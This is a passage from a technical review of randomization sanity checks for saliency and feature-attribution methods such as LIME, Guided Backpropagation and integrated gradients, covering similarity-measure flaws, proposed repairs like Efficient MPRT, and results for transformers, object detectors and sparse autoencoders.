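Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 paper does give figures for LIME in a different experiment. They explained 190 Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing using a network trained on such pictures, and then using three networks trained for other tasks. One had learned to recognize handwritten digits, another to tell birds from dogs, and the third was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The table shows how similar each of these three networks' explanations were to those from the clothing network.

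| Method | Measure | Digits | Birds and dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Rank correlation | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| LIME | SSIM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation | 0.034 | 0.067 | −0.045 |
| Kernel SHAP | SSIM | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.078 | 0.25 |
| Guided Backpropagation | SSIM | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The standard errors of LIME's rank correlations are between 0.03 and 0.04. Only the value of 0.18 is clearly above zero, and it is still small. LIME and Kernel SHAP each rank the parts of a picture quite differently when the model has learned something else. Yet the SSIM values suggest that the maps look moderately or even very similar.

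The black background may be responsible for some of this similarity. With the default replacement, every model gives a black segment a score of about zero, so large areas of the maps look flat regardless of the model. Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 before computing SSIM, which turns these areas into two flat patches with positive levels a and b. The SSIM of two such patches is approximately

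2ab / (a² + b²)

Levels of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.92, although nothing in the patches matches except that both are flat.

The background also complicates the rank correlation. LIME estimates its coefficients from random masks, so the black segments get scores slightly above or below zero, and their order depends on chance. This pulls the correlation towards zero, even between two runs on the same model. The rank correlations may therefore exaggerate the effect of the parameters, while the SSIM values may understate it.

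### Fixed segments make maps look alike

LIME usually computes the segments from the image alone, before it queries the model. Every pixel in a segment gets the same score, so the outlines in the map follow the same segment borders for every model. In a photograph, those borders often follow the edges of objects, so even a map of random scores may show the outline of a bird's wing.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured a consequence of this in *SAM*. They ran LIME several times on 1,735 ImageNet photographs with different random seeds, which determine the masks it draws. The maps for one model differed clearly from run to run by SSIM and rank correlation, but their histograms of gradients, which record the edges in a map, stayed highly correlated. Bansal and colleagues attribute this similarity in edges to the "strong structural bias" that the segments impose.

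A randomization test that uses histograms of gradients could therefore find LIME's maps similar even if the scores were unrelated. Comparing the d coefficients directly avoids this problem. It also stops large segments from counting more than small ones, as they do in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

The choice of segments can matter more than the choice of masks. Bansal and colleagues scored explanations by how quickly the class probability rises as the highest-scoring pixels are added to a blank image. Changing the number of segments made the dataset's average score vary 130 times as much as changing the seed did. The seed's effect mostly averages out across a dataset, but it can still matter to someone examining the map for a single photograph.

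### Change from one run to the next

Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's maps for photographs changed with the random seed. They compared one seed with four others, and the maps varied both for ordinary networks and for networks trained to resist small changes to the pixels. Changing the number of queries from 500 to 1,000 also changed the maps. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples less weight, but these results suggest otherwise for photographs.

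LIME's noise may come partly from how it fills in the segments it removes. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compares ordinary LIME with a version that fills the missing segments with realistic content from a generative model. Across five random seeds, ordinary LIME's heat maps were noisy and varied, while the new version's were more consistent. The new version did worse on some photographs.

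Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) had already warned in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. According to Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's summary of that work, the sources of uncertainty include random sampling, how close the samples are to the input, and differences between data points.

The linear fit gives a rough idea of the size of the noise. With n equally weighted queries, the standard error of each coefficient is about

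2σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the linear model cannot capture. For 1,000 queries this is 0.063σ, and halving it takes four times as many queries. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients eventually settle down as n grows, but their guarantee is too loose to be useful here. With 50 segments and the default settings, it requires more than 10³⁹ queries.

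Noise matters most when a model's evidence is spread over many segments. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if a particular shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers p segments and all masks have about the same weight, each of those segments gets a score of about

1/2ᵖ⁻¹

If a shape lies within one segment, that segment scores 1. If it covers ten segments, each scores about 0.002, even though hiding any one of them would change the detector's output from 1 to 0. Only one random mask in 1,024 leaves the whole shape visible, so with 1,000 queries the standard error is also about 0.002, and the ranking of the segments is largely random.

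Sampling noise affects how to read a randomization test. Suppose half the variance in LIME's scores comes from the model and half from sampling noise. Two runs on the same trained network would then have a correlation of about 0.5. If the scores for the trained and randomized networks also have a correlation of 0.5, randomization has had no visible effect, although a drop from 1 to 0.5 looks large. A fair test would measure the similarity between runs on the trained network with different seeds, then check how much lower the similarity is between runs on the trained and randomized networks.

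A tester can also use the same segments and masks for both networks. M is then the same in both cases, and the explanations differ by M(y − y′), where y′ is the randomized network's outputs, so the explanation stays the same if the outputs do. When there are only a few components, as in audioLIME, using every mask removes all sampling noise.

### When different models get the same explanation

LIME uses only the model's outputs, so two models that agree on all the altered images get the same explanation, however much they differ elsewhere. A photograph divided into 50 segments has about 10¹⁵ possible masks, and LIME normally tries 1,000 of them. The altered images all come from that one photograph, so the parameters may determine how the model treats other photographs, or a pattern that no mask creates, without affecting the explanation.

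Because half-masked photographs look unlike ordinary ones, a network could be built to respond harmlessly to them and behave differently on real images. Slack and colleagues demonstrated LIME's vulnerability to adversarial attacks in 2020, and Garreau and Mardaoui mention it as a well-known weakness.

Two models can get the same LIME scores even when their outputs differ. LIME reduces 1,000 outputs to 51 numbers, one for each segment and one for the intercept, so many different sets of outputs lead to the same coefficients. For example, a second trained model with outputs of 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0 for the masks 00, 01, 10 and 11 gets scores of 0.65 and 0.15, the same as the trained model in the table. But when segment 1 is hidden, showing segment 2 lowers the second model's output by 0.1 and raises the first model's by 0.1. LIME averages the effect of segment 2 over the cases where segment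 1 is hidden and where it is shown, so its scores cannot reveal this difference, even with every possible mask.

The quality of the fit does help in this case. The linear model accounts for 99% of the variance in the first model's outputs and 88% in the second's, which suggests that the second depends more on combinations of segments. For some behaviour, though, no linear model of the segments is adequate. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". The whole picture has the tone, so the presence or absence of particular segments cannot explain the prediction.

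### How far the evidence supports the claim

The evidence does not support the claim that LIME ignores a model's parameters. Under LIME's formula, any parameter change that alters the average outputs with and without a segment also alters that segment's score. The audioLIME test showed such a change without any sampling noise, and LIME was among the better methods in the 2020 randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

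There is still little direct evidence for photographs, where the original dispute arose. The rank correlations near zero come from small pictures of clothing, and they compare networks trained on different data rather than a trained network with a randomized one. They also lack a comparison with repeated runs on the same network, so it is hard to say how much of LIME's map changes when, for example, only the middle layers of an image classifier are randomized.

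A narrower criticism of LIME is justified. Its display can make an untrained network's explanation look as definite as a trained one's, and the segments give both explanations the same outlines. Someone who looks at a single picture may not notice that the parameters have changed, even though the coefficients differ.

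## Is the randomization test itself a good test?

Critics of the randomization test mostly agree that explanations should depend on the model's parameters, but they dispute whether the size of the change measures the quality of a method. The test measures the similarity between two maps. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes the original test as treating a method as more faithful the faster this similarity falls. However, as noted earlier, LIME's sampling noise lowers the similarity even if the model stays the same, so a lower similarity does not necessarily indicate a better method.

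### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues point out a weakness of SSIM. Its formula contains the covariance σ_AB of two patches A and B only in the factor

(2σ_AB + c₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂)

Suppose the means and variances are fixed and the covariance is not negative. The absolute value of the SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and it is at most

c₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂)

which is close to zero unless both patches are nearly flat. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance. A method that fills the map with random numbers, without using the model at all, therefore gets the best possible score.

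Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for a normalized mean squared error. This error is about 2 for two unrelated maps with means close to zero, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to that value in the paper's experiments.

Noise can even hide a complete failure. Imagine a method that returns a pattern taken only from the photograph, with a variance of 1, plus fresh noise with a variance of v. Two such maps have a covariance of 1, and each has a variance of 1 + v. If their means are equal and we ignore the small constants, their SSIM is

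1/(1 + v)

Without noise, the SSIM is 1 and the method fails the randomization test. With v = 9, the SSIM is 0.1, which looks like an excellent result even though the method still does not use the network.

Explaining the trained network twice would expose this trick, and LIME needs the same control. But it does not help with the plain gradient, which gives the same map every time. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies from pixel to pixel much as noise does, an effect known as gradient shattering, and new parameters produce a new noise-like pattern. So the gradient depends on the parameters, but the low similarity between the maps before and after randomization doesn't show that its pattern is informative.

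Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method for the lowest similarity after randomization may select a noisier explanation.

### Blurring the image gives a different ranking

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with a faithfulness test that changes the image instead of the network. They replaced the 30 regions with the highest average scores in a map, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy of the photograph. Each region was 8 or 15 pixels wide. If the map highlights the parts that the network relies on, the probability of the class should fall quickly.

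The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided Backpropagation did badly in the randomization test compared with the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the blurring test, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat all three.

The disagreement does not show which test is right. Binder and colleagues concede that partly blurred images are unnatural too, and that altering the image in a different way would give different results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that such tests are sensitive to the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one.

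Other evaluations are harsher. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that four common faithfulness measures usually rank methods differently, and that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map, can outscore the best real methods. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) examined two other measures. One did not distinguish randomly chosen pixels from real explanation methods, and the other distinguished them clearly only for a vision transformer.

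Guided Backpropagation may also have an advantage in the blurring test that has little to do with the network. Blurring removes edges and fine texture, and Guided Backpropagation's maps consist largely of edges, so the method probably selects the regions that blurring damages most. An edge detector might do well for the same reason, which would make it a useful control.

### What random upper layers leave intact

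Even a perfect explanation method would produce somewhat similar maps before and after the upper layers become random, according to Binder and colleagues. They split the network into lower layers φ, which keep their trained parameters, and upper layers g, which get random ones:

f(x; θ_R) = g(φ(x); θ_R)

If φ does not depend on a pixel, then neither does f, whatever g is, so the correct score for that pixel is zero both before and after randomization.

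They illustrated this with VGG-16. They kept everything up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and explained the results with LRP. The surface of a lake and the grass around a golf ball stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the ball itself stayed visible. When they explained the total activation at layer 12 instead of a class score, the map already showed a similar pattern.

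This argument shows that some similarity is legitimate, but not how much. It applies only to the pixels that φ ignores, and random upper layers can still reorder the scores of all the others. It also can't explain why maps stay similar once the whole network is random, because no trained lower layers are left. Binder and colleagues suggest measuring the change only where φ responds to the input, which would be much like leaving out the black pixels of an MNIST digit.

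Skip connections preserve more than the pattern of ignored pixels. Each block in a ResNet adds its own input to the output of its weighted layers, turning a signal h into h + F(h; θ), so h still passes through when F is randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomization were significantly correlated. For one layer near the output, they used LRP to separate the two routes. The part of the explanation that came through the skip connection barely changed, while the part from the weighted layers changed a lot but was too weak to alter the total much.

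They describe this with a local approximation:

f(x; θ_R) ≈ A(x; θ_R) + B(x)

Only A depends on the random parameters. If a method explains a sum by adding the explanations of its terms, as integrated gradients does, its map contains a part, E(B, x), that stays the same when the parameters are randomized. A method that removed this part to score better on the test would be less faithful.

The skip connections are a good defence when a single layer in the middle of the network is randomized, but a weaker one in a cascade that starts with the output layer, because randomizing that layer destroys the prediction. In the experiments of Hedström and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, as soon as the first layer in the sequence was randomized. Anyone who randomizes single layers should report how much the outputs changed, because a similar map is correct if the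 outputs hardly changed.

### Large activations tend to stay dominant

The second theorem of Binder and colleagues concerns a unit in the first random layer. The unit receives two groups of activations from below, n_L large ones and n_S small ones, and every large one is at least K times every small one. The new weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0. Given that the weighted sum of the large group is positive, the probability that the small group's sum is at least as big is no more than

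½ − (1/π) arctan(K/√(n_S/n_L))

For two groups of equal size with K = 5, the bound is ½ − arctan(5)/π ≈ 0.063, or about 6%. It is this low because each sum is a normal variable whose spread grows with the size of the activations. The group with large activations has at least five times the spread of the other group, whose sum is therefore rarely larger in magnitude.

The bound weakens if there are many more small activations than large ones, rising to 25% when there are 25 times as many. Binder and colleagues estimated the bound from the activations of three trained networks and found that it was usually low, partly because many activations are close to zero.

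They then prove a link between activations and explanations for gradient times input, Shapley values and one form of LRP. Suppose two inputs feed only this unit, the unit has a positive score, and both inputs contribute positively to it. The input with the larger contribution then gets a score at least as large in absolute value. Regions with strong activations in the last trained layer should therefore tend to stay bright in the explanation after the layers above it are randomized.

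The theorem covers a single unit, and its extension to a whole network rests on examples. The proof about scores also does not directly explain the failure that attracted the most attention, that of Guided Backpropagation, because that method's rule does not multiply the signal by the activations. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, small activations in the higher layers gave nearly the same maps as large ones, which also counts against the idea.

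None of these arguments explains why methods that suffer from rank collapse give almost the same map for two different classes in one trained network. Every parameter has its trained value in that comparison, so skip connections and activations that survive randomization cannot explain the similarity.

### One object, one sensible map

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the parameter test much as the NeurIPS reviewer objected to the label test. If an image contains only one object, as MNIST images and many ImageNet photographs do, a correct map for a random network may still highlight that object, because random filters respond to it. The maps for the trained and random networks can then be similar even if the method works perfectly.

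They express the test in the language of causal inference. The task determines both what the model learns and which images the tester explains, so they average the effect of training over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (E(fₜ, x) − E(f′, x)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here fₜ is a network trained on task t and f′ is a random one. They call the task a confounder, but it is more accurate to say that the size of the effect depends on the task. The test compares two maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the confounding path in their diagram. They are still right that a method that looks insensitive on one task may respond clearly on another.

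Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should treat the image differently from a random one:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On complete digits, Guided Backpropagation's maps for this network and for a random one were clearly different.
- **A digit and a shape.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network needed.
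- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed a picture from one group of five classes, such as espresso, beside a picture from another group, such as baboon. The label always came from the first group. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 until it reached about 77% accuracy.

In the espresso example, the fine-tuned network's map highlighted only the espresso. The maps for a random network and for the pretrained network before fine-tuning covered both pictures. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed the randomization test on all these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

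Their results show that Guided Backpropagation is not an edge detector, which would have highlighted the baboon in every case. But the evidence consists of example maps, and the comparisons involve whole networks. Guided Backpropagation is known to depend on the lower layers, and that may be enough for it to pass, because a network whose task doesn't involve baboons can learn filters that suppress them long before the output layer.

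A harder case is an image in which the network must recognize two objects, such as Selvaraju and colleagues' picture of a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation can apparently show that a network discards part of an image, but it could not separate the two classes in this picture.

A researcher can build a two-object task to test what a method can do, but an auditor has to explain the images a system actually receives. If most of those images show one object, a map highlighting that object will be weak evidence about the network, even if the method would do better on other images.

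### Averaging out the noise

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström et al. (2023) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomization test (MPRT), called Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT. Hedström et al. (2024) give the formulas and compare the results.

Smooth MPRT deals with noisy gradients. It averages the explanations of N noisy copies of the image before comparing them:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σ E(f, x + gᵢ), (1/N) Σ E(f_l, x + gᵢ) )

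where ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM, f_l is the network with its layers randomized as far as layer l, and each gᵢ is a draw of Gaussian noise. With N = 1 and no noise, this is the original test. The scores changed steeply up to about N = 50 and little after that, so Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies.

Smooth MPRT was run on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The SSIM for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rose sharply, which means these two methods did worse than before. The SSIM for Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule hardly changed. This supports the claim that noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were.

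The correction was small, though. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If noise were the main reason for the differences between methods, averaging should have reduced them far more.

Each average in the formula is exactly what SmoothGrad computes, so Smooth MPRT is the original test applied to a smoothed version of every method. This adds the assumption that a score for the smoothed map also holds for the noisy map, which is the one a user of the plain gradient sees. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing the noise may bias the result, and that the test cannot properly separate SmoothGrad from the method it smooths. Smooth MPRT also requires 50 times as many explanations.

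### Comparing complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT gives up the comparison of two maps. It measures how complex each map is and reports the relative increase after the whole network becomes random:

q = (ξ(E(f′, x)) − ξ(E(f, x))) / ξ(E(f, x))

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram. The computer sorts the scores of a map into B bins, 100 in these experiments, and calculates

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

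where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The idea is that a random network's output is more uncertain, so a faithful map should become less orderly too. A positive q counts in a method's favour.

For example, suppose a map has 90% of its scores in one bin and 10% in another. Its entropy is 0.33, using natural logarithms. If randomization spreads the scores evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69 and q is 1.13.

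This solves the problem with pure noise. Random scores have about the same entropy before and after randomization, so q is close to zero, as it is for a map that never changes. Random scores consistently ranked lower than in the original test, though in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below them.

A drawback is that the histogram ignores where the scores are. If randomization moved every score to a different pixel, the map would change completely and q would be zero. If it kept all the scores in the same order but stretched the gaps between them, the rank correlation would be 1 and q could still be large. A correct map can even lower q. A random network whose output is constant should get a map of zeros, which has no entropy, so q is −1.

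The number of bins is another choice, which Hedström and colleagues made by trial because the standard statistical rules gave inconsistent results. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses Efficient MPRT for classifiers of satellite and aerial images, and pairs it with a second test that compares the maps for two classes in the same trained network. The second test is a sensible addition because it checks whether the map depends on the class without needing an unrealistic network.

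### How much the repairs change

Hedström and colleagues ranked ten methods and a set of random scores with both the original test and Efficient MPRT. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The two tests gave considerably different rankings. Guided Backpropagation, which did worse than the gradient and SmoothGrad in 2018, ranked above them under Efficient MPRT. No method was the best in all four settings.

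A different ranking may not be better, so they also evaluated the tests themselves. A reliable test's scores and rankings should stay stable after tiny changes to the images or the network, but change after disruptive ones. They combined four such criteria into an overall score between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal. The table shows their published overall scores, averaged over four sets of explanation methods.

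| Setting | Original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

One of the repaired versions had the highest score in each of the 16 comparisons, but the improvement is clear only on MNIST. On photographs, the gains are at most 0.02. The scores also measure only how consistent a test is, and a perfectly consistent test can still reward the wrong property.

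### The order of randomization asks a different question

Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing layers from the input upward might avoid the problem of surviving activations, because it destroys the trained features that the upper layers receive. Hedström and colleagues compared this order with randomizing from the output down on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy collapsed equally fast in both orders, but every method's map changed more when randomization started from the input, and the differences between methods shrank. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected, now changed clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

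They see this as an argument for starting from the input. It also makes the test easier to pass for a method that uses only the lower layers. Such a method will respond at the first step, and no later step can show that it is insensitive to the layers that separate the classes. Efficient MPRT has the same weakness because it compares the trained network only with a completely random one.

Despite its faults, the top-down cascade is therefore still needed to test whether a method depends on the upper layers. Running several orders gives more information than choosing one. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs several on a method that, like LIME, works with masked inputs. The method explains how close two items are in a model's internal representation. After the first layer was shuffled, the rank correlation was between 0.09 and 0.30 whether the test ran from the top,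 from the bottom or on single layers.

### Pass or fail

Recent papers use the test in both ways. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses it as a pass-or-fail check on a classifier that explains its decisions through parts of birds and aircraft. On 200 test images of each, randomizing the learned class prototypes reduced accuracy from about 92% to 1.5% and the rank correlation from 1 to 0. Noise could also produce a correlation of 0, but the paper reports that the scores add up to the model's output almost exactly, which arbitrary numbers would not normally do.

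*Hidden Monotonicity* cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and describes the test as a complementary diagnostic. But it calls one setting of its method the "best" because that setting had the lowest similarity, which is the kind of comparison Binder and colleagues warned against.

Whether a method passes or fails is still only informative if the similarity measure is suitable. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map, built into a vision transformer, that barely changed after full randomization when measured by cosine similarity (0.963 with the original). But the rank correlation of its patches had turned negative, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches had fallen to 10.9%, about what chance would give.

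The cosine is misleading here because all the scores are positive and vary little. The maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) rank their two parts in opposite orders, but their cosine is 0.995. The same paper reports cosines close to 1 for RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the model's outputs. So even a method that uses only the model's outputs can appear to fail because of the measure.

An unchanged map also does not prove that the calculation behind it stayed the same. *Playing the network backward* treats the backward pass as a collection of routes from the output to the input, each with a probability. It compares the routes P and Q of two networks with the Hellinger distance:

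H = √(1 − Σ √(P(r) Q(r))), summed over all routes r

The distance between two networks is 0 if their route probabilities are identical and 1 if they share no routes. Under cascading randomization, it rose at the first random layer and then levelled off near the value for two fully random networks. The maps kept more of their structure. On a vision transformer, one form of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value after full randomization. Randomizing the parameters had changed the calculation, but much of that change disappeared when the method added up the routes at each pixel. Knowing this helps a researcher locate the problem, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the map, and the paper still counts the map as a failure.

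Hedström and colleagues found that randomizing parameters changed the explanations from all ten methods they tested, so all ten pass if any change is enough. A pass or fail is therefore nearly useless unless the tester says which layers were randomized. For example, SplitLRP would fail a test that randomized only VGG-16's last three layers, but could pass if the lower layers were randomized too.

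There is little disagreement on the basic principle. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method whose maps are independent of the model is unsuitable for debugging, and Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's predictions should change their explanations. A method fails if its map stays exactly the same when a change to the relevant parameters changes the model's outputs. But among methods that pass, a larger change in the map does not mean a better method. Binder and colleagues want the similarity score used "only" as "a binary test", and the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes separate measures of faithfulness and stability alongside this test.

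## Does the problem appear in language models and other kinds of network?

Most randomization tests have used convolutional image classifiers. Several of the reasons for failure are specific to these networks and their inputs, namely black pixels, small filters that slide over the image, and ReLU units. Text has no pixels and many transformers don't use ReLU units, so results from an image classifier such as VGG-16 may not hold for language models.

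### Integrated gradients on sentences

In the image experiments of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook AI traced much of the visual resemblance between integrated gradients maps to the multiplication by x − x̄. For the text experiments, they fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. They then ran the cascade on it, with ten random draws at each stage.

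On sentences, the median cosine similarity with the original explanation was close to zero with or without the multiplication, and the word scores looked arbitrary from the first randomized layer on.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain this by the way a language model reads its input. Each token, a word or part of a word, enters the network as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients scores every number in the list, and the researchers add these up to get one score per token:

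aₜ = Σₖ (xₜₖ − x̄ₜₖ) gₜₖ

where gₜₖ is the average gradient for the k-th number of token t. A pixel in a grey image has only one such product, so a bright pixel tends to get a large score whatever its gradient. A token has hundreds of products, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel. If a random network's gradients are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the token's score has mean 0 and standard deviation

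σ‖xₜ − x̄ₜ‖

The input can then affect the size of the score only through the length of this vector. If all tokens have vectors of similar length, the scores do not reproduce the input sentence.

The paper concludes that explanations are more sensitive to the parameters for text than for images, but it measured sensitivity with SSIM for photographs and cosine similarity for sentences. It also computed the signed rank correlation for both, and the median was near zero each time. Switching from images to text therefore mainly removed the visible copy of the input.

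The rank correlations varied more for text, as expected with short sentences. For two unrelated rankings of n items, the standard deviation of ρ is 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.45 for a six-word sentence and less than 0.01 for 50,000 pixels, so a test on text needs many sentences.

The image results have a numerical problem that the BERT results don't seem to have. The scores should add up to the change in the output, but on ten images the average squared error in this sum was 2.8 for the trained Inception network and 12.7 million at the third stage of the cascade. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think random parameters made the function less smooth, so a sum over a limited number of points no longer approximated the integral. Some of the change in the image maps may therefore come from this error. Using more points or replacing the ReLUs with softplus functions reduced it.

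### Attention in generative language models

A chatbot produces text one token at a time, and users may want to know which earlier tokens led to a given word. There seems to be no published randomization test of such attributions for large generative models. Researchers have mostly tested these attributions by changing the input or the model's attention weights and checking whether the output responds as the explanation predicts.

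In each layer of a transformer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. They are appealing as explanations because the model already computes them, but Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that simple uses of them, such as averaging over a layer's parallel attention heads, have proved unreliable. Their method uses experiments that delete earlier tokens to learn how much each head should count. It performs about as well as methods that need many deletions for every explanation.

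*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) intervenes more directly on GPT-2, OPT and two LLaMA models. It shifts 16% to 24% of the attention to other tokens, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Jain and Wallace had earlier found that changing the attention often barely affects a text classifier's predictions, although other researchers dispute that this rules out attention as an explanation.

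A transformer layer's attention weights depend only on that layer and the ones below it. Randomizing only the output layer makes the model's predictions useless but leaves every attention weight unchanged. Raw attention would therefore fail the first stage of a cascading randomization test on any transformer. Methods that use the model's output, such as integrated gradients or deleting tokens, do not have this flaw.

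### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. An extra classification token collects information from the patches for the final layer. Attention rollout, a common explanation method, combines the attention matrices A of successive layers:

Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I)Rₗ₋₁, starting from R₀ = I

The identity matrix I represents the skip connections, and the map is the classification token's row of the last R. The calculation does not use the final layer's parameters, so the map is the same for every class.

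Rollout also tends to produce flat maps when the parameters are random, because small random parameters make the attention weights nearly equal. If all n tokens receive exactly 1/n in each of L layers, every patch gets the same score, (1 − 2⁻ᴸ)/n. Two fairly flat maps have a cosine similarity close to 1 even if they rank the patches differently. This probably helps explain why, in *qZACH-ViT*, a gradient-based variant of rollout kept a cosine close to 1 after full randomization while its patch ranking deteriorated. Integrated gradients changed the most of the methods in that test, with a cosine of 0.628.

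Explanations have done better in other tests on vision transformers. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomizing the linear layers inside DeiT-small's attention modules, from the top block down, destroyed the maps its method produced. It shows example pictures as evidence but gives no similarity scores.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* tested a model built to be easier to explain. Its class score is a sum of contributions from individual image patches, and these contributions form the explanation map. After the classifier was randomized, the absolute correlation with the original map fell below 0.5, then levelled off as more layers were randomized. The remaining similarity is not necessarily a fault, because the map shows the terms that the randomized network adds up. The design reduces accuracy,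 with the larger version classifying 75.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.1% for a comparable ordinary transformer.

*Playing the network backward* found that explanations of both a transformer and a convolutional network kept some structure after randomization. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the histograms of gradients for one form of LRP still had a correlation of 0.469 after full randomization. On the convolutional network VGG-16, the correlation for another form of LRP was 0.457. Some of this correlation may come from components that the test left trained, so the results do not show whether transformers are better or worse than convolutional networks.

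Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, evaluated 13 explanation methods, including LIME, on eight networks. They found that rankings of the methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Sensitivity to the parameters was not one of their five criteria, but their results make it risky to assume that a pass or failure on VGG-16 will carry over to other architectures.

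### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names the object. An explanation can therefore address either the class score or a box coordinate, such as the position of the left edge. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested both kinds of explanation on three detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

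They scored the maps by eye on 15 images, using six criteria. A method gained a point if, for example, the texture of its map changed when the detector became random, and lost one if the random detector's map looked like the output of an edge detector. Passing added a further point, so the highest possible score was 7.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad |
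|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. For Guided Backpropagation, the architecture explains much of this. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so the method's special rule never applies, and its score of 7 is in effect a score for the plain gradient. Guided Backpropagation would also behave like the plain gradient in BERT and many vision transformers, which use a smoother function called GELU. The best-known failure of 2018 cannot arise in these models in its original form, though other backward rules may still cause rank collapse.

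Randomizing Faster R-CNN's parameters produced a checkerboard pattern in the explanation maps. This pattern raised the SSIM for Guided Backpropagation, even though the pattern shifted across the image.

Like the original test, this scoring favours noise, which would do well on most of the criteria. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a failure. It says all the methods pass because their maps changed, but describes Faster R-CNN as failing in its example pictures.

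### Dictionaries of internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, stands for one concept, such as legal terminology.

Sparse autoencoders describe what a language model represents across many texts rather than scoring the parts of one input, so they are not local explanations. Only the logic of the randomization test applies to both. If a quality score is as good for a random model as for a trained one, the score cannot show that the tool has found something the model learned.

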